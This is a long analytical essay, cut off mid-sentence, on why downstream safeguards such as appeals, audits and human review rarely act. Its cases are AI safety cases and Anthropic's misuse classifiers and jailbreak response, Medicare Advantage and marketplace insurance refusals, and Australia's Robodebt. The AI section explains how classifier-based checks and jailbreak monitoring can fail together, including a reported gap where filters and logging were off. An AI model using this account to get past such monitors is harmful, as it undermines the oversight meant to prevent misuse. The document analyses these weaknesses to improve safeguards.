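# Safety checks that exist on paper but are rarely triggered in practice

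## Safety cases and the later checks they count on

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should accept a system as safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and several AI developers have adopted it to explain why they think they can release a model. A safety case seldom relies on one safeguard. Because the first safeguard will sometimes fail, the argument usually includes later checks, such as appeals, audits, human review of flagged cases and incident response teams. Later checks are safeguards that can act only after an earlier decision or safeguard has gone wrong. Their contribution depends on how often they act when there is such an error, which is much harder to find out than whether they exist.

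### From nuclear plants to AI models

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following specific rules for product design. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach, because the rules did not push a company to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, the reviewer instead starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

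Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. They give a sketch for an imaginary AI model as an example. The sketch's objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million, and its argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event. The scope includes the model's size and training, as well as a later check in which an AI assistant watches what users do and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. Because the argument takes everything in the scope as given, the sketch doesn't require anyone to show that the member of staff reads the flags or acts on them.

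The omission matters little in that sketch, since a model that cannot do the harm hardly needs watching. The argument from inability stops working once a model is capable enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) therefore separates an "inability safety case" from a "control safety case", which takes account of the measures a developer puts in place against misuse. A control safety case depends on those measures, including the later checks.

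AI developers mostly encounter safety cases through their safety frameworks. A framework is a company's general plan for assessing and reducing the risks of its models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written safety cases into their frameworks. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme in 2024. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), the frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

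Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, doubt that AI researchers have borrowed the practice well. In older industries, a safety case is a document that engineers begin at the design stage and maintain until they decommission the system. AI researchers mostly use safety cases to argue that a model is safe to release because tests just before release found nothing bad enough to prevent it. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company had already decided. Their criticism has some force for later checks, because most of these act only after release, and a safety case that stops at release cannot contain their record. But Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although most practitioners think they do.

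### A worked example and its later checks

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example for AI, in which a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. To show that safeguards keep the risk below a threshold, the developer pays a red team to try to get round them and records how many hours the team needs to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests. A quantitative model then converts those hours into an estimate of risk. In the model, the time needed to evade the safeguards is added to the time a novice would need to reach a given chance of success without them, and some novices give up before then. The developer subtracts the harm expected if the assistant did not exist from the harm expected with the safeguards in place, and compares the result with the threshold.

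The first line of defence is training the assistant to refuse harmful requests and using classifiers, smaller programs that screen each request and answer and block the harmful ones. Several later checks back these up. A user who keeps making suspicious requests faces a suspension, then a warning, then a ban. If the recorded incidents are egregious enough, a human reviews them and reports the user to the authorities. The developer offers outsiders a bounty for reporting jailbreaks (techniques for getting round the safeguards) and retrains its models every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has learned of. Finally, the developer promises to correct the whole deployment within one month of seeing that the risk is on course to exceed the threshold, restricting access if necessary.

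Clymer and colleagues treat these checks very unevenly. They test bans properly. The developer tells red-team members when they would have lost their accounts and adds a time penalty, which a separate team has estimated by trying to get round the identity checks. The daily retraining gets some attention. Clymer and colleagues saw that it would hardly ever run during an evaluation, so they also have it run after every three fulfilled requests. If jailbreaks are rare, they suggest making many variants of each one and giving these to the red team. This is close to a seeded test, in which someone plants a known error in a process to see whether the check responds.

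The safety case contains no estimate of how often a serious incident would reach the human reviewer, how often the reviewer would recognise it, or how often a report to the authorities would lead anyone to act.

Much of the safety case depends on the one-month promise. Clymer and colleagues call the figure arbitrary, a stand-in for whatever time a developer conservatively expects to need. The safety case cites the developer's own policy as evidence that the developer will keep the promise. To test whether a month would be soon enough, they run a simulation with example values, in which a jailbreak appears that works on every request and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. A correction within one month of noticing therefore comes in time if somebody notices within about two months.

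Developers can take longer than that to notice a problem. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a US congressman, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of its recent incidents with models under test had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Those incidents were not jailbreaks, so they do not refute the simulation, but they suggest that the time to notice should be estimated separately. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response in drills before release. Drills would provide evidence for the one-month figure that the policy alone does not.

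### What a developer reports about its own checks

Anthropic has published a good deal about its later checks and is the main source for how a real developer treats them. The page where it logs its safety framework (Anthropic, 2026) still carries an October 2024 plan for four layers of protection against misuse. The first layer controls who gets access and on what terms. In the second, classifiers screen requests and answers in real time. In the third, slower and more thorough classifiers go over the traffic afterwards. In the fourth, staff detect jailbreaks and respond to them rapidly, escalating cases that need judgement to human reviewers. Each layer is meant to catch what got past the ones before it, an arrangement engineers call defence in depth.

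By February, when Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), it had "de-emphasized" the slower classifiers for this purpose because it had not found them actionable enough. The remaining checks behind the real-time screening were mainly the bounty programme, vendors who search the dark web for jailbreaks on sale, and the rapid response.

According to the February report, more than 100 hackers a month took part in the bounty programme, which pays up to $45,000 for a jailbreak. Anthropic had forecast that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten; it knew of none for more than six months before the report. It had fixed all but the most recent jailbreaks that hackers and testers had reported privately, but the fixes took longer than it had hoped, and it did not publish how long. Anthropic gave a coverage figure for its monitoring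 of AI agents inside the company, along with detection rates on test cases, but it had not evaluated how well the investigations that follow an alert catch a misbehaving model. It has since widened the monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The published rates cover the early steps of the process, where a check examines traffic and raises a flag. The report describes the later steps frankly but gives few figures for them.

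In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing the company, the power to request an outside review of these risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has a section on how such reviews work. The Next Web (2026) reported in August, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, that the trust had not requested a review and that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Four months without a request shows very little. The trust may have seen no need for a review, or it may be slow to request one even when there is a need.

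### Four steps from an error to its correction

A later check corrects an error only if four things happen. The check must cover the case, something must trigger it, the reviewer (a person or a program) must judge the case correctly, and somebody must carry out the remedy. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the classifiers screen every request, so coverage is complete. The trigger is a record of incidents serious enough for human review. The human reviewer must then tell a would-be attacker from a curious student, and the remedy depends on what the authorities do with the report.

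The share of errors that a check ends up putting right is its correction rate. It is the product of the four steps:

correction rate = P(covered) × P(triggered, given covered) × P(judged correctly, given triggered) × P(remedy carried out, given judged correctly)

Each probability here applies only to errors that have passed the previous step. The correction rate is the product of these probabilities, so it can't exceed the smallest of them. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time, the correction rate is about 66%. The activation rate is the share of errors that trigger the check, which is the probability of coverage multiplied by the probability of a trigger.

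The conditions matter because organisations tend to measure something slightly different. Coverage usually means the share of all decisions or actions that a check examines. A monitor that reads a random tenth of them will also read about a tenth of the errors. If it reads the most suspicious tenth instead, it may read nearly all the errors or, if the errors look ordinary, almost none. An appeals process covers every decision that someone has a right to appeal, and it is triggered when someone uses that right. Bodies that hear appeals often publish an appeal rate, which is the share of adverse decisions that are contested, and an overturn rate, which is the share of contested decisions that they change. Neither rate has errors as its denominator. An overturn rate of 80% shows that many of the people who appealed had good reason to, but not how many others had equally good reason and did not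 appeal.

A numerical example shows how much the activation rate matters. Suppose an organisation makes 100,000 decisions and gets one in 100 wrong, which makes 1,000 errors. It has three independent checks in sequence and believes that each catches 90% of the errors that reach it. If so, 100 errors survive the first check, 10 survive the second and one survives the third. The organisation could then write in its safety case that one decision in 100,000 stays wrong.

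But suppose the 90% comes from trials in which someone gave reviewers a case and asked for a verdict. It then measures only how well reviewers judge the cases they are given. If only 10% of errors trigger each check in ordinary operation, each check catches 90% of that 10%, or 9% of all errors.

| Errors left per 100,000 decisions | Each check catches 90% | Each check catches 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 1,000 | 1,000 |
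| After one check | 100 | 910 |
| After two checks | 10 | 828 |
| After three checks | 1 | 754 |

On paper, three checks that each catch 90% of errors let through only one error in a thousand. If each check is activated for only 10% of errors, 754 get through. Better reviewers would hardly help, since even perfect judgement would leave 729. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would leave 686. Raising activation to 20% would help more, leaving 551, but this is still far more than the one expected on paper.

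### What a quiet check can mean

An organisation doesn't know how many errors it makes. It can count only the corrections each check makes, which equal the number of errors multiplied by the correction rate, and both are unknown. In the example above, with activation at 10%, the first check makes 90 corrections in 100,000 decisions and leaves 910 errors uncorrected. Another organisation, with only 100 errors and a check that catches 90% of them, would also record 90 corrections but have only 10 errors left. A check that almost never acts may therefore be part of a process with few errors, or it may be failing to respond to them.

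Anthropic faced this ambiguity in February. Its vendors had found no universal jailbreaks in the private online spaces they tried to enter, and the company said it was hard to tell whether there were none or the vendors had failed to get into the right places.

A larger instance was under way at the time. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August risk report, from May 2025 until April 2026 the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors talk to the company's models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so none of this traffic reached a reviewer. In terms of the four steps, coverage was zero. The February report, written while the gap was open, rated the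 risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it had not considered the feedback platforms.

After finding the gap, Anthropic ran one of its models over every message people had sent in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-team transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The checks had been silent both because there was apparently little to catch and because they could not have caught it. However, staff would not have seen a harmful conversation that the model failed to flag. Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but concluded that similar unknown problems were now more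 likely and revised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

Finding this out took a search outside the normal process. Such searches usually use seeded tests and independent samples. In an independent sample, people outside the process judge a random set of cases again to find errors that nobody contested.

### Checks that fail together

Multiplying the checks, as in the table, is valid only if they are independent, meaning that an error that gets past one is no more likely than any other error to get past another. Defence in depth is appealing mostly because, under this assumption, three mediocre barriers add up to an excellent one. When real checks share something, as they often do, the errors that get past one tend to get past the next. If the same tenth of errors sets off all three checks in the example, about 900 errors remain instead of 754.

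A later check sometimes has the same trigger as the safeguard before it. In the safety case from Clymer and colleagues, the classifiers that block harmful requests also log the incidents that lead to bans and human review. A jailbreak that fools the classifiers leaves nothing in the log, so it doesn't trigger the later check either. A user who experiments will probably still leave a trail of failed attempts before finding a jailbreak that works, but one who buys a finished jailbreak may leave none. The bounty programme does not depend on the classifiers in this way, because outsiders trigger it, and they have their own reason to report.

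Checks can also depend on a shared component that nobody had recognized. For the contractors' traffic, a single setting disabled both the real-time screening and the record that any later review would have needed. Access controls were also weak for these contractors. Outside vendors vetted them, and according to Anthropic, many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even the less demanding kind of weapons-seeker it plans for. A rapid response to jailbreaks would not have helped much either, because nobody needed a jailbreak while the filters were off.

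## Appeals against US insurers' refusals of care

American health insurance is one of the few fields with figures on both appeals and errors. Insurers report how many refusals people appeal and how many appeals succeed. The health department's inspector general also once had outside experts review a random sample of refusals. That review gives a rough estimate of how many wrongful refusals the insurers corrected, and it shows how misleading the appeal figures would be on their own.

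### How a refusal becomes an appeal

Medicare is the US government's health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over. About half of its members have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the cover. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, and the insurer has to cover at least what traditional Medicare covers. Since the payment stays the same whatever care the member receives, an insurer can gain by refusing treatment. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) calls this incentive a central concern about the payment model. (HHS OIG is the inspector general's office.)

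Under prior authorization, a doctor needs the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. Almost all Medicare Advantage members face this requirement for some services, mostly expensive ones such as chemotherapy and stays in hospitals and nursing facilities. Insurers use it to prevent unnecessary care and hold down costs.

A patient whose insurer refuses a request can go without the treatment, pay for it or appeal. The doctor can also appeal. The first appeal goes to the insurer. If the insurer upholds its refusal, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer, a government contractor called the independent review entity. A patient who loses there can appeal to an administrative law judge and eventually to a federal court.

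Coverage is therefore complete, but none of these stages begins unless somebody files the first appeal.

### The figures for 2024

In 2024, insurers made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions and refused 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in whole or in part. A partial refusal might allow 10 of the 14 therapy sessions a doctor had asked for. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers overturned 80.7% of those, again in whole or in part. These figures come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), in which the health policy research organisation analysed data that insurers must file with the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all refusals that insurers reversed on appeal:

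0.115 × 0.807 ≈ 0.093

Appeals thus reversed about 9.3% of refusals, or some 380,000, and about 3.7 million stood. The share of wrong refusals that appeals corrected depends on how many refusals were wrong. It would be about 9.3% if all of them were, and could be nearly 100% if only a tenth were.

Appeal and reversal rates differ widely between insurers. At Kaiser, people appealed only 1.6% of refusals, compared with 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser also overturned the smallest share on appeal, 51.0%, while Centene overturned 95.5%. Appeals therefore reversed fewer than one in 100 of Kaiser's refusals. Kaiser is unusual in that it generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors. Those doctors may seldom ask for anything Kaiser would wrongly refuse, or they may be reluctant to appeal. The figures are compatible with both explanations.

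Appeals have become somewhat more common since 2019, when people appealed 7.5% of refusals. The overturn rate stayed above 80% every year from 2019 to 2024. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives a rate of 67% for 2025, but this covers only non-urgent requests at six large insurers, so it may not reflect a real fall. The 2025 figures come from a new rule that requires insurers to publish percentages but not counts. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of refusals on appeal does not have to disclose whether it rejected every appeal or received none.

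### One week's refusals, judged again

For its 2022 report, HHS OIG obtained a list of all the refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. These insurers covered nearly 80% of Medicare Advantage members. OIG drew a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals, 247 of which were eligible. Experts in Medicare's billing and coverage rules checked each case, and physicians examined those that depended on medical need. If a physician thought the treatment was necessary or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three discussed the case and had to reach consensus.

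This procedure probably favoured the insurers slightly. A single physician could decide that a treatment was unnecessary, but the whole panel had to agree that it was necessary.

HHS OIG estimated that 13.3% of the refusals concerned requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. That amounts to 1,631 of the week's 12,273 refusals. By the standard of what traditional Medicare would have covered, these refusals were wrongful. HHS OIG also estimated that 2.8% of refusals, or 343, both concerned requests that met the rules and ended in a reversal within three months. The confidence interval here runs from 1.4% to 5.7%. An appendix to the report confirms that the 2.8% is part of the 13.3% and not an addition to it. The share of wrongful refusals that insurers corrected within three months is therefore:

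343 ÷ 1,631 ≈ 21%

Dividing 3% by 13%, the rounded figures in the report's main text, gives 23%, or roughly a quarter. The unrounded figures give a share closer to a fifth.

HHS OIG gives no confidence interval for the share of wrongful refusals that insurers had reversed after three months, and the interval would be wide. Insurers had reversed nine of the 30 wrongful refusals in the sample, or 30%. The share falls to 21% after weighting, because HHS OIG deliberately took fewer cases from the insurers with the most refusals. For a share of 21% in 30 cases, a simple 95% interval runs from about 10% to 38%, and the weighting would probably widen it. It is still fairly safe to conclude that most wrongful refusals had not been reversed after three months.

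Nearly all the failures occurred because nobody appealed. Of the nine reversals, seven followed an appeal, one followed an inquiry by the doctor, and one followed a conversation with a medical director. Insurers reversed every wrongful refusal in the sample that was appealed and authorised the treatment. This is not strong evidence that they always judge appeals correctly, because if they corrected only 80% of appealed wrongful refusals, a run of seven would still occur about one time in five. But nobody had appealed the remaining 21 wrongful refusals, so better judgement on appeal could not have helped those patients.

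One patient was a 64-year-old with a pacemaker, chest pain and shortness of breath. The insurer refused a CT scan because the patient had not had an x-ray first, though the physicians thought the scan was necessary to rule out an aneurysm. Another patient, a 91-year-old with worsening back pain, had to complete six weeks of treatment before having an MRI. Medicare's rules contained neither requirement.

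HHS OIG also sampled payment refusals, in which an insurer declines to pay for care already received. It estimated that 18.1% of these were wrongful (11.7% to 26.8%) and that insurers had reversed about 35% of the wrongful ones within three months. The report lists 26 wrongful payment refusals from the sample. Insurers had not reversed 15 of them, but they reversed 12 of those 15 when HHS OIG asked for the files. HHS OIG left these 12 reversals out of its estimates because they might not have happened without the request.

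Most of these errors were apparently easy to recognise once someone looked. One insurer found that a fault in its claims system might have affected 163 other requests for payment. Insurers also made errors of judgement. Another insurer authorised an operation to replace a patient's defibrillator, then refused the bill six times and reversed its decision only after HHS OIG's request.

### Why the overturn rate is a poor guide to errors

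Estimating wrongful refusals from the overturn rate on appeal gives a much higher figure than an independent sample does. In 2019, insurers overturned more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed. If they were wrong equally often in all 12,273 refusals from the week HHS OIG studied, more than 9,800 were wrongful, six times the 1,631 (13.3%) that HHS OIG estimated from its sample. For the 4.1 million refusals of 2024, the overturn rate gives 3.3 million errors and the sample rate gives about 545,000.

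The two percentages are only roughly comparable. The 80.7% from 2024 covers all Medicare Advantage insurers and includes partial reversals, while the 13.3% comes from 15 insurers in one week of 2019. The rules have also changed. In 2019 it was unclear how far insurers could apply their own stricter medical criteria, and HHS OIG could not determine whether CMS would have considered all the wrongful refusals improper. Since 2024, according to KFF, insurers' requirements may not make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's. These differences are unlikely to account for the sixfold gap.

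This is partly because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. People appealed only 7.5% of all refusals in 2019, but about a fifth of the wrongful ones in the sample. Appealed refusals are therefore far from typical.

An insurer may also have been right to refuse a request and right to approve it later, because the doctor sent in a missing test result or the patient's condition changed. According to HHS OIG, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 1.5 million requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those refusals (5.7%) after an appeal. In the 2019 sample, 2.8% of refusals were both wrongful and reversed. If the two years were similar, roughly half of all reversals corrected a refusal that had been wrong from the start, though the confidence interval around the 2.8% allows for anything from a quarter to nearly all.

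An insurer that reverses a refusal after receiving more paperwork may still have been wrong to refuse at first. In one of the sampled cases, an 81-year-old woman with cancer waited five weeks for a CT scan to show whether it had spread. Her insurer reversed its refusal after her doctor appealed and sent more information, but the physicians who reviewed the case for HHS OIG thought the original request had contained enough information.

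CMS audits some insurers each year and checks a sample of their refusals. It could in principle use these audits to regularly estimate the rate of inappropriate refusals, but as of 2022 it did not. An insurer's own audit may not cover individual decisions. UnitedHealth recently reviewed its medical policies, which inform decisions to approve or refuse care, and found minor problems with how it develops them. Pifer Parduhn (2026) pointed out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the review did not examine how the company applies those policies.

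### Nursing facilities and the insurers' reply

In June 2026 the inspector general published two more reports on the care patients need after leaving hospital. The first, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy. In June 2024, 19 insurers refused 12% of requests for admission. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of these refusals, and the insurers overturned 95% of the refusals that were appealed. naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group, handled half of all requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves, and the insurers overturned 97% of its refusals that were appealed.

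A MedPage Today article, reposted as Awesome Capital's *Private Medicare Denies Long-Term and Rehab Care at Exceedingly High Rates* (2026), reports about 13,500 refusals, 2,445 appeals and 2,313 reversals. UnitedHealth received 42% of the appeals, or roughly 1,000, and overturned 99.7% of those refusals, upholding only about three. The other insurers together overturned about 91% of the refusals appealed to them.

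HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients necessary care, and said the overturn rate raised concerns about the refusals that nobody appealed. There were about 11,000 of these. Appeals corrected every error if all of these refusals were justified, but only 18% of errors if 95% of them were wrong, as was the case for refusals that people appealed. The data are compatible with any share from 18% to 100%. Healthcare Dive reported that the investigators said they could not tell from their data whether refusals were inappropriate. They plan to review a sample of case files on post-hospital care, as in 2019, which should narrow the range considerably.

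The second report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more expensive kinds of care. The same 19 insurers refused 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and 54% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation. They overturned 36% and 43% of the refusals that were appealed, compared with 95% for nursing facilities. But people appealed about a third of the refusals, so the share of all refusals overturned was not much lower, at about 14% for inpatient rehabilitation and 17% for nursing facilities.

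The insurers' association, AHIP, replied that the inspector general had left out the reasons for the refusals. *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026) reports AHIP's argument that many refusals are administrative, for example because documents are missing or the plan does not cover the service. AHIP added that insurers often overturn a refusal because the doctor's office has since supplied the missing information. It also cited the inspector general's earlier estimate that Medicare had paid rehabilitation facilities $5.7 billion for care that was not reasonable and necessary.

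An overturned refusal need not have been a mistake, as AHIP says, but this explains UnitedHealth's record only if nearly every patient who appealed had a sound case that merely lacked a document or needed some other correction. Many patients who did not appeal might then have had sound cases too, and would have gone without care because of paperwork. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher whom Connole interviewed, suggests requiring insurers to give a reason for every reversal. This would show how often the first decision was wrong on the information available at the time, though only for refusals that people appeal.

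Another industry group, the Better Medicare Alliance (2026), objected that the data were from 2024 and that insurers had since dropped about 6.5 million prior authorizations, including more than 15% of those in Medicare Advantage. Dropping these requirements should reduce wrongful refusals, but it does not make people more likely to appeal against the ones that remain.

### Marketplace plans and automatic referral

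Outside Medicare, appeals can be much rarer. The Affordable Care Act's marketplaces sell insurance to individuals, many of whom have no cover through an employer. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers on the federal marketplace refused 19% of claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or about 85 million claims. Customers appealed about 263,000 of these refusals (0.3%), and insurers upheld 66% of the refusals that were appealed.

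| Refusals | Appealed | Overturned on appeal | Share of all refusals reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all prior authorization, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | about a third | 43% | about 14% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | about a third | 36% | about 12% |
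| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| Marketplace plans, claims after treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | about 34% | 0.1% |

The marketplace row is not directly comparable with the others. It covers refusals to pay for care that patients have already received, and insurers gave a lack of medical necessity as the reason for only 5% of them. Another 25% were for administrative reasons, such as a duplicate claim or missing information. A doctor's office can often correct such a claim and resubmit it without an appeal. KFF's count excludes claims that insurers paid after resubmission, but it includes refused claims that a doctor replaced with new ones.

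Even so, there are too few appeals to correct more than a small share of errors. If just 1% of the 85 million refusals were wrong, there would be 850,000 errors. Appeals reversed only about 90,000 refusals, so they could have corrected at most about one error in nine.

When a marketplace insurer upholds its refusal, the customer may have a right to an outside review but has to request it, and many people are unsure whether they have this right. Customers requested at least 5,881 outside reviews in 2024, about 4% of upheld refusals. In Medicare Advantage, upheld refusals are automatically referred for outside review, so nearly all of them trigger this check.

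Automatic referral may also affect how insurers handle appeals themselves. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that insurers look more closely at appeals when they know an outsider will see every refusal they uphold. This could help explain why Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of refusals on appeal in 2025, compared with 43% in marketplace plans and 47% in the privately managed part of Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Neither has automatic medical review by an outsider. Patients and their treatments also differ across the three groups, so the comparison is weak evidence. Insurers might also reverse correct refusals to avoid outside scrutiny, which would raise the overturn rate even if they made no more errors.

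Refusals are referred automatically to an outside reviewer only after a first appeal to the insurer. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers upheld around 91,000 refusals on appeal, about 2% of all refusals. The 88.5% that nobody appealed never reached the outside reviewer.

### Prediction software at naviHealth and fast sign-off at Cigna

NaviHealth's program nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay by comparing the patient with earlier ones. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that the company had let the program's predictions override doctors' judgement. UnitedHealth replied that the program helps plan patients' care but does not make coverage decisions, and that those decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach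 of contract to proceed. Healthcare Dive reports that patients have also sued Humana over such technology, and that a Senate report in 2024 found steep rises in refusals after UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS began using algorithmic tools.

The plaintiffs in Minnesota put the program's error rate at more than 90% because patients win more than 90% of appeals, but they also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Applying the success rate of appeals to all refusals overstated the number of wrongful refusals sixfold in the comparison with the 2019 sample, and here the estimate would rest on an even smaller share of refusals. The 97% overturn rate for naviHealth in 2024 does not establish the program's error rate either, because it measures how often the company's refusals of admission to nursing facilities were overturned on appeal, rather than how often its software was wrong.

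At Cigna, another large insurer, the disputed check was a doctor's signature. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that a Cigna program picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis on an approved list. Company doctors then signed the refusals, often in batches and without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, according to ProPublica, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

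Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. If so, a mistake leaves the patient with a bill rather than without treatment, but the doctor is no more likely to catch it. Every refusal went to a doctor to sign, so this check, unlike an appeal, did not depend on anyone complaining. But 1.2 seconds is hardly enough time to read a claim, let alone find out whether the program was wrong.

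## Appeals against automated debt and fraud notices in Australia and Michigan

Australia and Michigan both used automated systems to accuse people of taking benefits they were not entitled to. Australia's scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019, and Michigan's unemployment insurance system, MiDAS, issued automated fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. The accused had to start an appeal themselves, and some had not heard of the accusation, whereas a patient whose insurer refuses a treatment usually knows about the refusal and has a doctor who can appeal. Both governments later reviewed the cases on a large scale, so we can compare the errors corrected on appeal with the total number of errors.

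### Calculating a debt by averaging

Australia pays benefits fortnightly and reduces them for people who earn more than a certain amount in a fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits, while their employers report to the tax office. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two sets of figures for years. Its officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year, and asked employers for details if they could not resolve a discrepancy with the recipient.

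Robodebt shifted the work of explaining income discrepancies to the recipients. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, investigated how the scheme came about and why it lasted. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains that the department asked people to go online and account for discrepancies that could be five years old. If they did not reply, could not explain the difference or agreed with the employer's figure, the computer used income averaging, which divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period, often a whole year. The computer then recorded an overpayment wherever the average was high enough to reduce the benefit.

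Suppose a student earns nothing for half the year and receives the full benefit. She then leaves benefits for a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight over all 26. The computer calculates that she earned $1,000 a fortnight while on the full benefit, and generates a demand for some of the benefit back. She reported everything correctly and owes nothing. Whiteford, who wrote a report for the commission, noted on Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

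By law, a person's benefit depends on actual income in each fortnight, so average income could not prove a debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving the final settlement, Beach (2026) records that the government admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

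### Few appeals reached the tribunal

Recipients could ask the department for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that can set government decisions aside. According to figures given to a Senate committee and reported by YourLifeChoices, 450 people appealed to the tribunal from July 2016 to March 2018. Of the 416 cases it had decided, the tribunal set aside 141 debts (34%), varied 10 and left 265 unchanged.

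An exact appeal rate would require the number of debts the department raised in the same 21 months, but a smaller number is enough to set an upper limit. The Royal Commission found that the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people by 27 January 2017. If all 450 appeals had come from this group, 0.45% of its members would have appealed, and the 151 debts that the tribunal set aside or varied would amount to 0.15%, or about one in 660. The real shares must have been lower, because the department went on raising debts for another 14 months.

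The number of errors is known unusually well here, because every debt based only on averaging lacked a lawful basis and so counts as an error. The number of people who owed nothing at all is unknown. Some had been overpaid, and the government eventually refunded or cancelled the averaged debts whether or not the person had owed something.

The tribunal's overturn rate understated the number of errors, unlike the insurers' rate, which exaggerated it. The tribunal left nearly two-thirds of the debts unchanged, but this does not show that Robodebt was mostly sound. Some of those debts may have been based on payslips by the time the tribunal saw them, and some tribunal members may have accepted income averaging.

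The commission's overview gives no figure for internal reviews, and a figure might not mean much. National Legal Aid's *Rethink Robo-debt* (2019), a submission from Australia's publicly funded legal services, describes clients who asked for the review they were legally entitled to and got an informal "reassessment" instead, often without a decision letter giving reasons. Some then had to go through a "subject matter expert" before they could get a formal review, which had to come before any appeal to the tribunal.

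Recalculation corrected far more debts than the tribunal did. SBS's *One in three robo-debts quashed on appeal* reports that the government admitted 20,000 people who had received automated notices owed less or nothing. The department corrected each person's figures but kept the method.

### Rulings that changed one case at a time

A successful appeal corrects one debt, but it can also reveal that the rule behind the debt is wrong. If the department then changes the rule and reopens the old cases, it also corrects the debts of people who never appealed.

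For this kind of error, a low appeal rate need not matter much. Suppose a faulty rule produces N wrong debts, and each has an independent chance q of ending in a successful appeal. The chance that at least one appeal succeeds is:

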